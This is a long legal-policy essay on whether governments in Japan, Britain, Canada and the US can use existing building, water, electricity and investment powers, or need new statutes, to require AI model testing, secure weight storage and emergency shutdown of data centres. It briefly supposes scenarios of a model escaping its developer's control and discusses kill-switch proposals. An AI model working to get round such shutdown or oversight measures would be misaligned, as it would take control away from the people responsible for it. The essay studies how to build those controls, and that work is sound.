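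The Administrative Procedure Act of 1993 defines administrative guidance as guidance, recommendations, advice or similar acts that ask a particular person to do or not do something to achieve an administrative aim. The request must fall within the authority's functions and must not be a formal decision. Yamamoto, in *行政指導の違法性に関する一考察*, points out that people who are legally free to refuse often find it hard in practice. A developer, for example, may comply because it might need the same officials again next year.

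The act tries to keep guidance voluntary:

- Article 32 says that guidance depends on voluntary cooperation, and forbids officials to treat people worse because they did not comply.
- Under Article 33, once an applicant has made clear that it will not follow the guidance, officials may not obstruct the exercise of its rights by continuing to press it.
- Article 34 covers officials who have a licensing power but cannot use it in the case at hand, or do not intend to. They may not pointedly mention the power to make someone comply.
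- Article 35 requires officials to make clear what they want, why, and who is responsible, and normally to put this in writing if the recipient asks.

These articles do not apply to guidance by prefectures and municipalities, though many have adopted similar rules. The Supreme Court had already set limits for local authorities in two disputes about blocks of flats.

### Waiting for a building permit

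The first dispute arose in Shinagawa, Tokyo. In October 1972 a builder applied for building confirmation, an official finding that a plan complies with the building rules. The inspector had 21 days to answer and essentially no discretion, because any plan that complied had to be confirmed. The neighbours objected to the building, and in December Tokyo officials asked the builder to reach an agreement with them. The builder cooperated and met the neighbours more than ten times.

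In February 1973 the officials announced plans for new height limits, which would take effect on 19 April. They asked the builder to redesign the block to fit the limits, and said the builder would get no confirmation until it had settled with the neighbours. If the talks dragged on, the builder would have to redesign the block anyway. On 1 March the builder complained to the body that reviewed building decisions and demanded an answer to its application.

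In 1985 the Supreme Court of Japan held Tokyo liable for the delay from that day on. An authority may withhold a confirmation for a reasonable time while the applicant is voluntarily cooperating with its guidance. It must stop withholding it once the applicant has sincerely and clearly refused to cooperate further without a decision. The exception is for special circumstances in which the refusal would offend ordinary ideas of justice, when the applicant's losses are weighed against the public interest that the guidance serves.

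Even the earlier part of the delay needed a connection with the law. The judges noted that local authorities had a statutory duty to protect residents' safety, health and surroundings, and that the building act was meant to protect life, health and property. Protecting a neighbour's sunlight fits those aims well. Guarding against an AI model's dangerous abilities would fit only if "life" and "health" were read so broadly that a building inspector could vet almost any business.

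Danger near the site can justify a longer wait. In a 1982 case that Ishizaki summarises, a Tokyo ward waited about five months before permitting special vehicles to use the roads, because it feared a violent clash between a builder and local residents. The Supreme Court found the delay lawful. So a ward could probably postpone a decision briefly if a crowd threatened to storm a data centre, but it would have to decide once the danger had passed.

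### No agreement, no water

Musashino, another city in the Tokyo area, went further. From October 1971 it used development guidelines to ask builders of large blocks to get the consent of neighbours who would lose sunlight, and to contribute money for schools. The guidelines had no legal force, but in them the city warned that it might withhold water and sewerage from anyone who ignored them.

One developer ignored them, at least in part. By November 1977 its new block was almost finished and buyers were waiting to move in. The city sent back the developer's application for water, and in January it twice refused applications from 22 of the buyers. People began moving in during February, and the developer had to run water from another of its buildings next door. The city did not relent until October.

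Prosecutors charged the mayor under the Water Supply Act, which makes it a crime for a water supplier to refuse a customer without a "justifiable reason". The trial court convicted him, and the Tokyo High Court dismissed his appeal. The High Court judges thought the guidelines useful and accepted that the city could hold back its answer for a while to encourage the developer to cooperate, but they said that refusing water to people who were about to move in was like a siege.

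The mayor argued that the water and building laws both aim at a better living environment, so the city could use one to support the other. The judges agreed that the laws share that aim at the most general level, but said the legislature had given each its own means. The water act is meant to improve the environment through a supply of clean and plentiful water, and its powers of compulsion cannot be used for other policies. The High Court thus firmly chose the narrower description of the act's purpose. The British judges in the pensions case had the same difficulty deciding how generally to describe a law's purpose.

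It did make one exception, allowing a city to refuse water if supplying it would itself seriously damage the public interest. A government might extend this to electricity and argue that nobody should have to power a machine that is about to cause a catastrophe. That argument might well succeed with good evidence of an imminent attack. A company's refusal to have its models tested is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that officials do not know what the models can do.

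The Supreme Court upheld the mayor's conviction in 1989. In a separate case, a court ordered him to repay 1.5 million yen that the city had spent on lawyers for his criminal defence (Courts of Japan). Few British ministers who lose a judicial review face anything comparable. Kunitachi, a city in western Tokyo, later sued its former mayor over the compensation it had to pay a developer for unlawful measures against a large block of flats (Maeda, *国立マンション事件にみる市の施策と長の賠償責任*).

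Musashino's request for money also reached the Supreme Court. In 1993 the court considered the case of a builder who had reluctantly paid about 15 million yen towards schools after the city refused to reduce the amount. He knew what had happened to the developer who resisted. The court held that the city had in effect compelled him to pay, which went beyond guidance and could make it liable in damages. Someone who gives in to pressure may therefore still have the right to complain, and an AI company that accepted testing under similar pressure could use the same argument.

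### When a refusal is genuine

A real shortage can justify refusing to supply water. Shime, a fast-growing town near Fukuoka, had struggled for years to find enough water. It refused supplies to new blocks of more than 20 homes, and in 1990 it turned down a developer who planned 420 flats. The Supreme Court of Japan interpreted "justifiable reason" in light of the water act as a whole and noted that water is a precious resource. Judicial Yuan's *請求締結供水契約事件*, a Taiwanese summary of the 1999 ruling, explains that the town had tried other remedies at some cost and still expected a serious shortage. The court upheld the refusal. The case resembles the Canadian order against cryptocurrency mines, since in both the problem was the customer's consumption.

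An authority can lawfully make a single request even where a long refusal would be unlawful. In 1981 the Supreme Court of Japan rejected a builder's claim against a city that had returned his application for water once and advised him to correct a breach of the building rules first. After receiving that advice, he had done nothing for more than a year and a half.

### A data centre that will not agree to testing

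Suppose the foreign company applies for building confirmation on 1 April, and the city asks it to let outside experts test its models. The company has no objection in principle and negotiates until June. It then writes that it will not accept the terms and wants its decision now. If the plans comply with the building rules, *Shinagawa* requires the city to confirm them promptly. The city could argue that refusing to test a dangerous model offends justice, but the company would reply that no Japanese law requires the test. (Private inspection bodies now do much of this work anyway, so the city may not even control the timing.)

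The city's position is better for the period before June, because the company was cooperating. But the company could still object that the request was unrelated to building or to the city's functions, which would make even a short delay hard to justify.

The grid connection is more complicated because regional companies run Japan's electricity networks. The Electricity Business Act requires them to carry electricity to customers in their area unless they have a justifiable reason to refuse. A court would probably interpret "justifiable reason" much as the judges interpreted the water act. A shortage of capacity would count, as in Shime, and so would a risk of the site destabilising the network. A network company could therefore insist on an orderly way to disconnect 300 megawatts, which covers part of requirement (c), the emergency shutdown. A refusal to let experts test a model for biological-weapons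 skills would not normally count as a justifiable reason.

Officials might instead privately ask the network company to delay the application. The data-centre company would then have no formal decision to challenge under Article 30. It could sue the network company for a connection, or sue the state for damages, since Yamamoto notes that courts treat guidance as an exercise of public authority when they decide such damages claims. But it would be hard to prove that officials had made the request, because a phone call leaves little evidence and engineers can give many plausible reasons for a delay.

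If companies really are competing for capacity, the government could try to give priority to those that accept testing, somewhat as the British covenant favours those that meet its terms. A company that refused would argue that a lower place in the queue is the worse treatment that Article 32 forbids. That objection seems strong unless a statute or published rule on capacity makes testing relevant.

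### Foreign investment and J-Power

Investment screening gives Japanese ministers a firmer legal basis for intervening. Under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, foreign investors must notify the government before making certain investments in sensitive industries. Ministers examine whether an investment is likely to harm national security, disturb public order, hinder the protection of public safety or have a significant adverse effect on the smooth running of the economy. They may recommend that the investor change or drop the plan, and can order it to do so if it does not agree.

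The first such order concerned electricity. In 2008 TCI, a British investment fund, owned 9.9 per cent of J-Power, a Japanese electricity company, and wanted to raise its stake to as much as 20 per cent. J-Power owned important transmission lines and was preparing to build a nuclear power station at Oma, in northern Japan. TCI wanted higher returns for shareholders. Ministers feared that its influence could reduce long-term investment in the network and disrupt the country's nuclear policy. TCI offered to give up its votes on some of these matters, but in April the government recommended that it drop the plan. TCI refused, and in May ministers ordered it to stop, on the ground that the purchase might disturb public order.

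TCI did not go to court and later sold its shares, so no judge decided whether "public order" covers a steady electricity supply or whether the fund's promises would have been enough. Critics thought the government was protecting a cosy domestic company from a demanding shareholder. Ministers could reply that a country that imports most of its energy has good reason to treat a power failure as more than a commercial problem.

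The Japanese grounds are more useful for AI safety than the British ones because a minister can describe loss of control over an AI system as a danger to public safety. A British minister has to present it as a matter of national security. Theft of model weights by a hostile state would fall under national security in either country.

A court would probably also give ministers broad latitude, since decisions about foreign investors involve similar concerns about security, diplomacy and national interest to the decision on McLean's visa. As in Britain, the company's best argument would be that the danger does not come from the investment, since a Japanese-owned developer could run the same untested model.

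The act can reach a new data centre as well as a takeover, because buying the shares of a newly created Japanese subsidiary can count as an investment. Investors often include promises in their notifications to get clearance. These promises let a government obtain secure storage of weights, and perhaps testing, without issuing an order that someone might challenge, but they carry the same risk of overreach as TikTok's undertakings in Canada.

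### What the AI Promotion Act allows

The AI Promotion Act of 2025 gives the government a proper basis for asking businesses to cooperate. It makes the prime minister head of an AI strategy headquarters and requires the government to adopt a basic plan and prepare guidelines in line with international standards. The government can investigate and give advice when AI has harmed people's rights, but businesses face no penalty if they fail to cooperate.

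A ministry could therefore publish guidelines recommending all three AI-safety requirements and ask the data-centre company to follow them. This request would be within the ministry's functions, but it might be outside a building inspector's. If the company refused, the ministry could ask again with better arguments, but it could not fine the company or close the site.

The act might also influence how courts read other statutes. In *Shinagawa* the judges considered the general duties of local government alongside the building act. By analogy, the government could argue that officials who apply electricity or building law may now take national AI policy into account. The company has the stronger argument, because the Diet, Japan's parliament, considered AI directly and chose to rely on cooperation without penalties. Officials who withheld a permit until a company cooperated would be adding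 a penalty that the Diet had left out.

### Going to court in Japan

A claimant normally has six months from learning of a decision to ask a court to revoke it, and at most a year from the decision itself, which is longer than British law usually allows. If officials do not answer a company's application, the company can ask the court to declare their inaction unlawful and, in the same case, to order them to decide. The Diet added this mandatory order to the act in 2004. Courts can grant temporary relief, but only in urgent cases.

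An AI-safety group would find it harder to sue in Japan than in England. Anyone other than the recipient of a decision must show a legal interest in having it revoked. Article 9, as published by Japanese Law Translation, requires judges to consider the purposes of the statute when deciding whether that interest exists. Someone who lives near a dangerous factory may have such an interest, but a campaigner who fears that a data centre will produce a dangerous model probably does not, at least under a statute about buildings.

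Under Article 31, a court may declare a decision illegal but leave it in force if revoking it would seriously harm the public. A court in Sapporo did this in 1997 after the government had taken land sacred to the Ainu, an indigenous people, to build a dam. The government had not properly considered the land's importance, but the dam was already finished. A court might similarly leave an unlawful shutdown requirement in place if removing the switches would be dangerous, but it would first consider the company's losses and whether compensation could cover them.

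Commonly cited estimates suggest that claimants win, wholly or partly, only about a tenth of the administrative cases that Japanese courts decide at first instance. There seem to be no separate figures for improper purpose. *裁量の審査に関する最高裁判所の裁判例*, a collection that includes McLean's case, lists only the two bathhouse judgments under that ground.

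## When a new act of parliament is needed

A minister whose power is too narrow can ask the legislature for a wider one. Legislation takes time and may fail, so ministers have good reason to try their existing powers first. But in some situations, no reading of an existing statute is likely to be enough.

### Where old powers run out

A new act is most clearly needed when the government's aim has no link to the purpose of the existing act, as when it uses a planning act to require tests of a model's biological-weapons skills. Officials can check for this by crossing out every mention of AI in the file and asking whether the department that holds the power would still want the condition. Network engineers would still want a 300 megawatt site to disconnect in an orderly way, but no planning officer would want the tests.

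A testing duty has to continue and change, because a developer may train dozens of models in one building and the tests that matter in 2027 may be useless by 2030. Planning and investment powers are poorly suited to this. A planning condition can bind a site for decades, but the council fixes its terms when it grants permission. Under section 97 of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990, a council can modify a permission for building work only until the work is finished, and it may have to pay compensation. The investment minister can call in each acquisition only once. A council could try to require "whatever tests the AI Security Institute recommends from time to time", but the company would not know what it was agreeing to, and the institute would be writing binding rules without a statutory power to do so.

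Many developers also never need a consent. One may rent computers in a data centre that opened years ago, and another may download a published model and retrain it on a few machines in an office. If AI-safety requirements apply only to new sites, a developer that wants to avoid them has a reason to move its training to an older building, where security may be worse.

### A policy that contradicts the act

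In 1972 Britain's Civil Aviation Authority licensed Freddie Laker's airline to run Skytrain, a cheap service between London and New York that passengers could not book in advance. One of the authority's four objectives under the Civil Aviation Act 1971 was to ensure that at least one major airline outside the control of state-owned British Airways had opportunities to provide services. Laker bought aircraft and waited for American approval.

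A new government then decided that British Airways should not face British competition on long-haul routes. The act let the trade secretary, Peter Shore, give the authority "guidance", and he used this power to tell it to license only one British airline on each long-haul route. Both Houses of Parliament approved the guidance. Shore also planned to withdraw Laker's designation under a treaty with the United States. Skytrain could not land there without that designation.

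Laker won in the Court of Appeal in *Laker Airways v Department of Trade* (1977), and Skytrain began flying in September 1977. The judges held that guidance could explain or supplement the act's objectives but could not reverse them. The act let ministers give binding directions only for particular reasons, such as national security. Shore also could not use the treaty to defeat Laker's licence, which the act protected and the authority could revoke only through a proper procedure.

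The votes in Parliament did not make Shore's guidance lawful, because they did not amend the act. Ministers who put AI safety into a national policy statement would face the same difficulty, though perhaps in a milder form, since Shore's guidance reversed an objective of the act, while most AI-safety requirements would add to a scheme without contradicting it. *Laker* is a bigger obstacle to a policy of never connecting AI developers to the electricity grid. The Electricity Act requires the minister to consider the need to meet all reasonable demands for electricity, and a ban would be hard to reconcile with that.

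### Rights and criminal penalties

A measure can also serve the statute's purpose and still need clearer wording in the statute to authorise it, if it seriously interferes with basic rights. The United Nations Act 1946 lets ministers make orders that seem "necessary or expedient" for carrying out certain decisions of the UN Security Council. In 2006 the Treasury used the Act to freeze the assets of people it had reasonable grounds to suspect of terrorism, who then needed official permission for ordinary spending.

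In *Ahmed v HM Treasury* (2010), the UK Supreme Court quashed an order that froze people's assets on suspicion alone. The Security Council had not asked for this, and the judges would not read general statutory words as permission for such a severe interference. If Parliament wanted to allow it, it had to say so openly and accept the political consequences.

Japan's Supreme Court reached a similar result in 2013. A 2009 health ministry ordinance had stopped pharmacies from selling most non-prescription drugs by post or online. The ministry wanted to protect patients, which is plainly an aim of a medicines statute. But the ban restricted the freedom to carry on a trade, and the court found that the act did not authorise it clearly enough. Later that year the Diet changed the law to allow most online sales.

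A large AI company is a less sympathetic claimant than a family that cannot buy groceries, and courts generally protect commercial interests less strongly. Even so, a government would be unwise to rely on general words to enter a developer's premises, copy its model weights, forbid it to publish a model or imprison a manager who refused a test, because courts expect the act itself to set out powers of that kind.

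### The case for using old powers

Passing an act can take a long time. UK Parliament's official list of stages for the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* shows that it was introduced in the Commons on 12 November 2025. It had to continue into a second parliamentary session, and more than a year later it was still not law. A minister could attach a condition to a connection much faster. If the condition worked badly, the minister could drop it for the next site, whereas a mistake in an act might last for years.

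But Parliament can move quickly when it wants to. After *Ahmed*, the Supreme Court refused to suspend its ruling, and a temporary act restoring the asset freezes became law two weeks after the judgment. (MPs had little time to read it, which is the usual price of speed.)

Old wording can also cover new technology. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete". Scientists then learned to create embryos by cloning, without fertilisation. Bruno Quintavalle, an anti-abortion campaigner, argued that the act did not cover these embryos. The House of Lords held in 2003 that it did, because Parliament had wanted to regulate live human embryos outside the body and had not known about this way of making them.

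An old power can work in an emergency, as one did in the pandemic. In March 2020 ministers used regulations under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984 to close businesses and tell people in England to stay at home. Simon Dolan, a businessman, argued that the act had never been meant for a national lockdown, but the Court of Appeal held that the act's powers were broad enough.

Both cases help a government that wants to use an old statute, but in each the new measure dealt with the kind of thing the statute was already about. One applied a statute on embryos to cloned embryos, and the other applied a statute on infection control to a lockdown. A minister who used an electricity power to stop a data centre from damaging the grid could cite the cases with some confidence, but they would be less helpful if he used that power to stop an AI model from explaining how to make a virus.

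Supporters of using existing powers for AI safety also argue that doing so is democratic, because elected ministers hold the powers and Parliament can question those ministers. They add that a government should not need new legislation for every new danger. But Parliament granted each power to deal with particular problems, and MPs who accepted broad wording for power lines may not have accepted it for software.

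### The pensions amendment of 2022

Parliament closed the legal gap exposed by the *Palestine Solidarity Campaign* case with a short amendment to a public pensions bill. Robert Jenrick, a backbencher and former housing secretary, proposed it during the Commons debates in February 2022. The government accepted it, and MPs approved it by 296 votes to 81.

Section 100 of the Public Service Pensions and Judicial Offices Act 2022 allows guidance or directions on investment decisions that would not be proper in light of "UK foreign and defence policy". The majority of the Supreme Court had thought this policy lay outside the pensions scheme, so Parliament wrote it in. The new wording also covers directions, which makes it harder to argue that ministers may control only how a fund reaches its decisions.

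After the amendment, ministers still had to use the new power to revive the old ban. They could also be challenged on narrower grounds. A minister who barred investments to help a British manufacturer but called this foreign policy would again be acting for an improper purpose.

An amendment for AI could be just as short. But the pensions case involved people who were already running a fund under the act, so Parliament did not have to extend the scheme to anyone new. Adding an AI purpose to planning law would not cover a developer that never applies for planning permission.

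### Electricity for AI in British Columbia

In 2024, between the trial and the appeal in *Conifex*, British Columbia's legislature added section 21.1 to the Utilities Commission Act, which gave the cabinet an express power over electricity for cryptocurrency mining. Bill 31 of 2025 extended the section to cover electricity for data processing and artificial intelligence.

The cabinet therefore no longer has to rely on a broad reading of its general power to direct the regulator. The legislature itself has also named particular uses of electricity, which greatly weakens Conifex's argument about discrimination between customers.

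The province then planned to make data centres compete for scarce power, offering 300 MW for AI and 100 MW for other data centres every two years. The hypothetical data centre would use the entire AI share.

It is less clear whether the cabinet could reserve that electricity for companies that have their models tested. The government would argue that if it may refuse electricity to all AI developers, it may refuse it to those whose models are untested. But under *Roncarelli*, a broad discretion to refuse does not allow refusal for any reason. A company would say that section 21.1 lets the cabinet distinguish AI from other uses of electricity, but not safe AI from dangerous AI, and that an energy statute is an unlikely source of a power to regulate AI safety.

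The government's position would still be better than before Bill 31, particularly under reasonableness review. The legislature could have removed any serious doubt by adding the safety of AI systems to the reasons for which the cabinet may act.

### New clause 12

Britain's most direct proposal came from Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, who wanted to add "last-resort powers" to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, Control AI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, supported the proposal. Eleven other MPs sponsored it, including two Conservatives. The text appears in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). In outline, it has five parts:

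1. *The power.* Ministers could make regulations allowing the secretary of state to order the shutdown of "data centres" or "AI systems used or deployed by a data centre" in an emergency.
2. *The trigger.* The secretary of state would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of important network and information systems, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. This means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services, significant damage to national security or defence, or "severe, large-scale harm to human life".
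3. *Preparation.* The regulations would have to make operators install the equipment needed for a shutdown, provide secure communication channels and hold regular exercises. After a shutdown, the operator would have to report the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening.
4. *Enforcement.* Breaking these rules would be a crime. Officials could also receive powers to close premises or turn off systems if they reasonably believed that someone was committing the offence, had committed it or might be about to.
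5. *Accountability.* After ordering a shutdown, the secretary of state would have seven days to report to Parliament and would have to seek a debate in each House. After using the enforcement powers, he would have to give the operator written reasons and tell it about its right to go to the High Court, which could cancel or change the requirements and order compensation.

As drafted, the High Court safeguard applies to the enforcement powers but not to the emergency shutdown order. An operator challenging the order would probably have to use ordinary judicial review, where compensation is much harder to get.

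The trigger is also narrower than the phrase "kill switch" suggests. An AI system counts as "used or deployed" only if it is available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. A model that escaped its developer's control during training, before anyone outside the company could use it, might not count. A model that helped someone make a pathogen would not meet the test either, unless it also compromised a network. Andrea Miotti, the head of Control AI, wrote in a post on X quoted by Computer Weekly that the amendment would also help if the government had reason to believe someone was developing superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) in Britain. The amendment would help much less if the developer kept that system to itself.

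Still, the clause covers most of requirement (c), the emergency shutdown, including drills. Testing and secure storage of weights would need other provisions.

### What it would have done to planning powers

Subsections (9) and (10) of the clause are especially relevant to repurposed powers. They would require the secretary of state to publish guidance on how planning, licensing and other authorities should use "their statutory powers" to help enforce the shutdown rules, and would require those authorities to have regard to the guidance.

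This would help a council that wanted to require a shutdown system, because it could point to an act of Parliament that told it to consider the matter, instead of relying on fire safety as it must now. But the word "their" might cause trouble, because the company would argue that the guidance could only explain powers the council already held and, citing *Laker*, could not enlarge them. The council would reply that Parliament must have expected the guidance to make some difference. The council's argument seems the better one for a condition about the layout of a switch room, but it would not support a condition requiring biological-weapons tests, which would have nothing to do with the shutdown rules.

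A drafter could avoid the argument by stating that authorities may impose conditions for the purpose of securing compliance with the rules. That would create a new power, whereas clause 12 only provides for guidance on existing powers.

### The government's reply

The Commons debated the clause on 16 June 2026. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records part of Sobel's speech, in which he pointed out that having data centres in Britain allows the government to regulate them. MPs did not vote on his clause. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records votes on three other amendments, all of which failed, before the bill passed its third reading without a division.

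The idea came up again in the House of Lords, where Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed emergency shutdown powers. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) covered the peers' call for them. Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron also tabled an amendment to add "an AI product or service" to the bill's definition of a relevant digital service (UK Parliament). It was a probing amendment, which peers use to make a minister explain the government's position. If adopted, it could have brought some AI companies directly under the cyber-security rules, whether or not they owned a data centre.

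In September the Cabinet Office rejected a proposed "kill switch" for dangerous AI. It said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking access in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing models elsewhere (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026, quoting a BBC report). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is very worried about advanced AI, also thought that switching off access would do little to protect anyone. The BBC considered the proposal unlikely to become law.

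The reply is right about a model running in Texas, but it is less convincing about a data centre in Kent that someone is using to attack hospitals, where turning off the machines might help. The government could instead have answered that Part 4 of the bill would already let ministers issue directions in the interests of national security. Such a direction might cover some emergencies, although sites might not have installed the equipment needed to obey it or practised using it.

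The Cabinet Office's reply could also cause legal trouble later. If a minister used a planning or electricity power to require shutdown switches for AI safety, the company would quote the reply to suggest that even the government doubted the switches would help. The foreign secretary had a similar problem with his officials' advice in the Pergau Dam case.

### The government's own clause

The government did not rule out all legislation. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government would not support a separate bill from Sobel against superintelligent AI but was exploring narrower action on national security. On 12 October the government announced measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). A week later it tabled its own AI amendment to the cyber bill.

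Smith says the new clause gives ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and require developers to run tests, with sanctions for those that refuse. That would come close to meeting requirement (a), and it could apply to a foreign developer whose model is used by a British energy company or data centre. Telecompaper describes the clause's aim more modestly, as helping the government understand how AI cyber-security incidents happen and prevent more of them.

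The difference between these descriptions could matter in court. If ministers used the clause to test a model for hacking skills, the company would have little basis for alleging improper purpose. But if they tested for biological-weapons skills, the company would point out that the clause is in a cyber-security act and that the government presented it as a way to deal with cyber incidents. A new power, like an existing one, can be open to a dispute about purpose even if it is broadly worded.

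Smith complains that this happened with very little scrutiny. The clause was introduced at the last main stage for amendments, and she expected only one day in which it could be properly examined. She also cites research finding that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. That does not show that the clause would cause more delays, but MPs might reasonably have wanted time to ask whether it would.

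The bill was still before Parliament in early December. Even after it becomes law, much of it will take effect only once ministers make regulations.

### The American comparison

The United States has relied more heavily on old security powers. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute about industrial supplies, requiring developers to report their largest training runs, their safety tests and how they protected model weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before a court had ruled on whether the statute allowed it.

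In *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* (2024), the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, surveyed the powers American agencies already held, including the Defense Production Act, export controls and emergency economic powers. The institute thought agencies could do some useful things with these powers, but that a robust regime would need legislation.

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats this as part of what had become a licensing system in practice, although a presidential order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement. According to Westminster Brief, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, cited foreign nationals'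 loss of access to Anthropic's Fable 5 as evidence that another country's decision could disrupt British public services.

Export controls are unusually convenient for an American government because the statute that authorises them excludes most ordinary judicial review. British courts are very reluctant to accept such exclusions, so a British minister should not expect the same freedom from review.

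American courts have been less accommodating about some other security powers. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that an emergency economic statute which let the president "regulate" imports did not let him impose tariffs. A month later a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Congress had created that power to guard against sabotage by adversaries. The Pentagon had used it after Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Lin thought the Pentagon was probably punishing the company for its public position. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under another statute while it considered the case. Both rulings on the designations were interim, but Lin's reasoning resembles that in *Roncarelli*.

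### Four ways to write the power

The quickest way to fix this is to add a purpose to an existing act, as Parliament did for pensions, but small differences in wording would matter. A section that let planners "have regard to serious harm from AI systems" would make AI safety a relevant consideration, but a company could still argue that a condition must serve a planning purpose and relate to the development. A section that let planners "impose conditions for the purpose of preventing serious harm from AI systems trained or run at the site" would overcome most of that argument. Courts could still decide what counts as serious harm, whether the condition was irrational and whether the system had any real connection with the site. Planners would also have to judge tests they do not understand, unless the act gave that job to another body.

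A narrow emergency power, such as clause 12, makes the purpose clear and is easier to defend as proportionate because ministers can use it only when the danger is grave. Most litigation would be about whether the trigger had been met. The operator could argue that no network had been compromised, that the AI system had not contributed, or that the minister had no reasonable grounds for thinking either had happened. It would probably have to argue this after the shutdown, with some of the evidence secret. Ministers might also be tempted to stretch "emergency" to cover a developer that was merely careless.

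A full licensing act would require a developer to obtain a licence before training or releasing a model above a certain size or capability. The regulator could change the conditions as the technology changed, and the duty would apply even if no one proposed a building project or an acquisition. This option leaves the least room to argue improper purpose, though a regulator that refused a licence to protect a domestic competitor would still lose in court. Companies would instead challenge the fairness of the procedure, the severity of the penalties and the definition of the threshold. They might also split a training run into smaller parts to stay below the threshold.

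A British court could not strike down the licensing act itself. A Canadian court could strike it down if a province had legislated on a federal matter or if the act violated constitutional rights. Japanese courts can also strike down unconstitutional statutes, though they rarely do. In Canada, a licensing act whose main aim was to prevent biological attacks would therefore be less likely to be struck down if it were federal rather than provincial.

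Finally, a legislature can let ministers add purposes by regulation, as the Enterprise Act lets them add public-interest grounds for intervening in mergers. This suits AI, whose dangers are hard to predict. But legislators dislike giving ministers power to amend an act, even in small matters. The cyber bill, for example, would let ministers change the list of subjects that certain official reports must cover. A Lords committee on delegated powers objected, and UK Parliament lists an amendment from Clement-Jones to remove the power.

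Courts read such powers narrowly too. A 2012 act on legal aid allowed the lord chancellor to add or omit types of legal service by order. He tried to use the power to exclude most people who had not lived lawfully in Britain for at least 12 months. In *Public Law Project* (2016), the Supreme Court held unanimously that a power to add or omit services did not allow him to exclude groups of people from them. Similarly, a power to add new "electricity risks" to an energy act might not let a minister add the risk that a chatbot will help a terrorist. The act would need to state that the minister may add harms from AI systems, and preferably require both Houses to approve each addition.

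Under any of these options, ministers would also have to decide what to do about conditions they had already imposed under the old powers. A new statutory purpose does not normally make an earlier decision lawful. The temporary act that followed *Ahmed* treated the quashed orders as valid, but Parliament is rightly wary of validating decisions retrospectively, and a company that had already won its case would object especially strongly.
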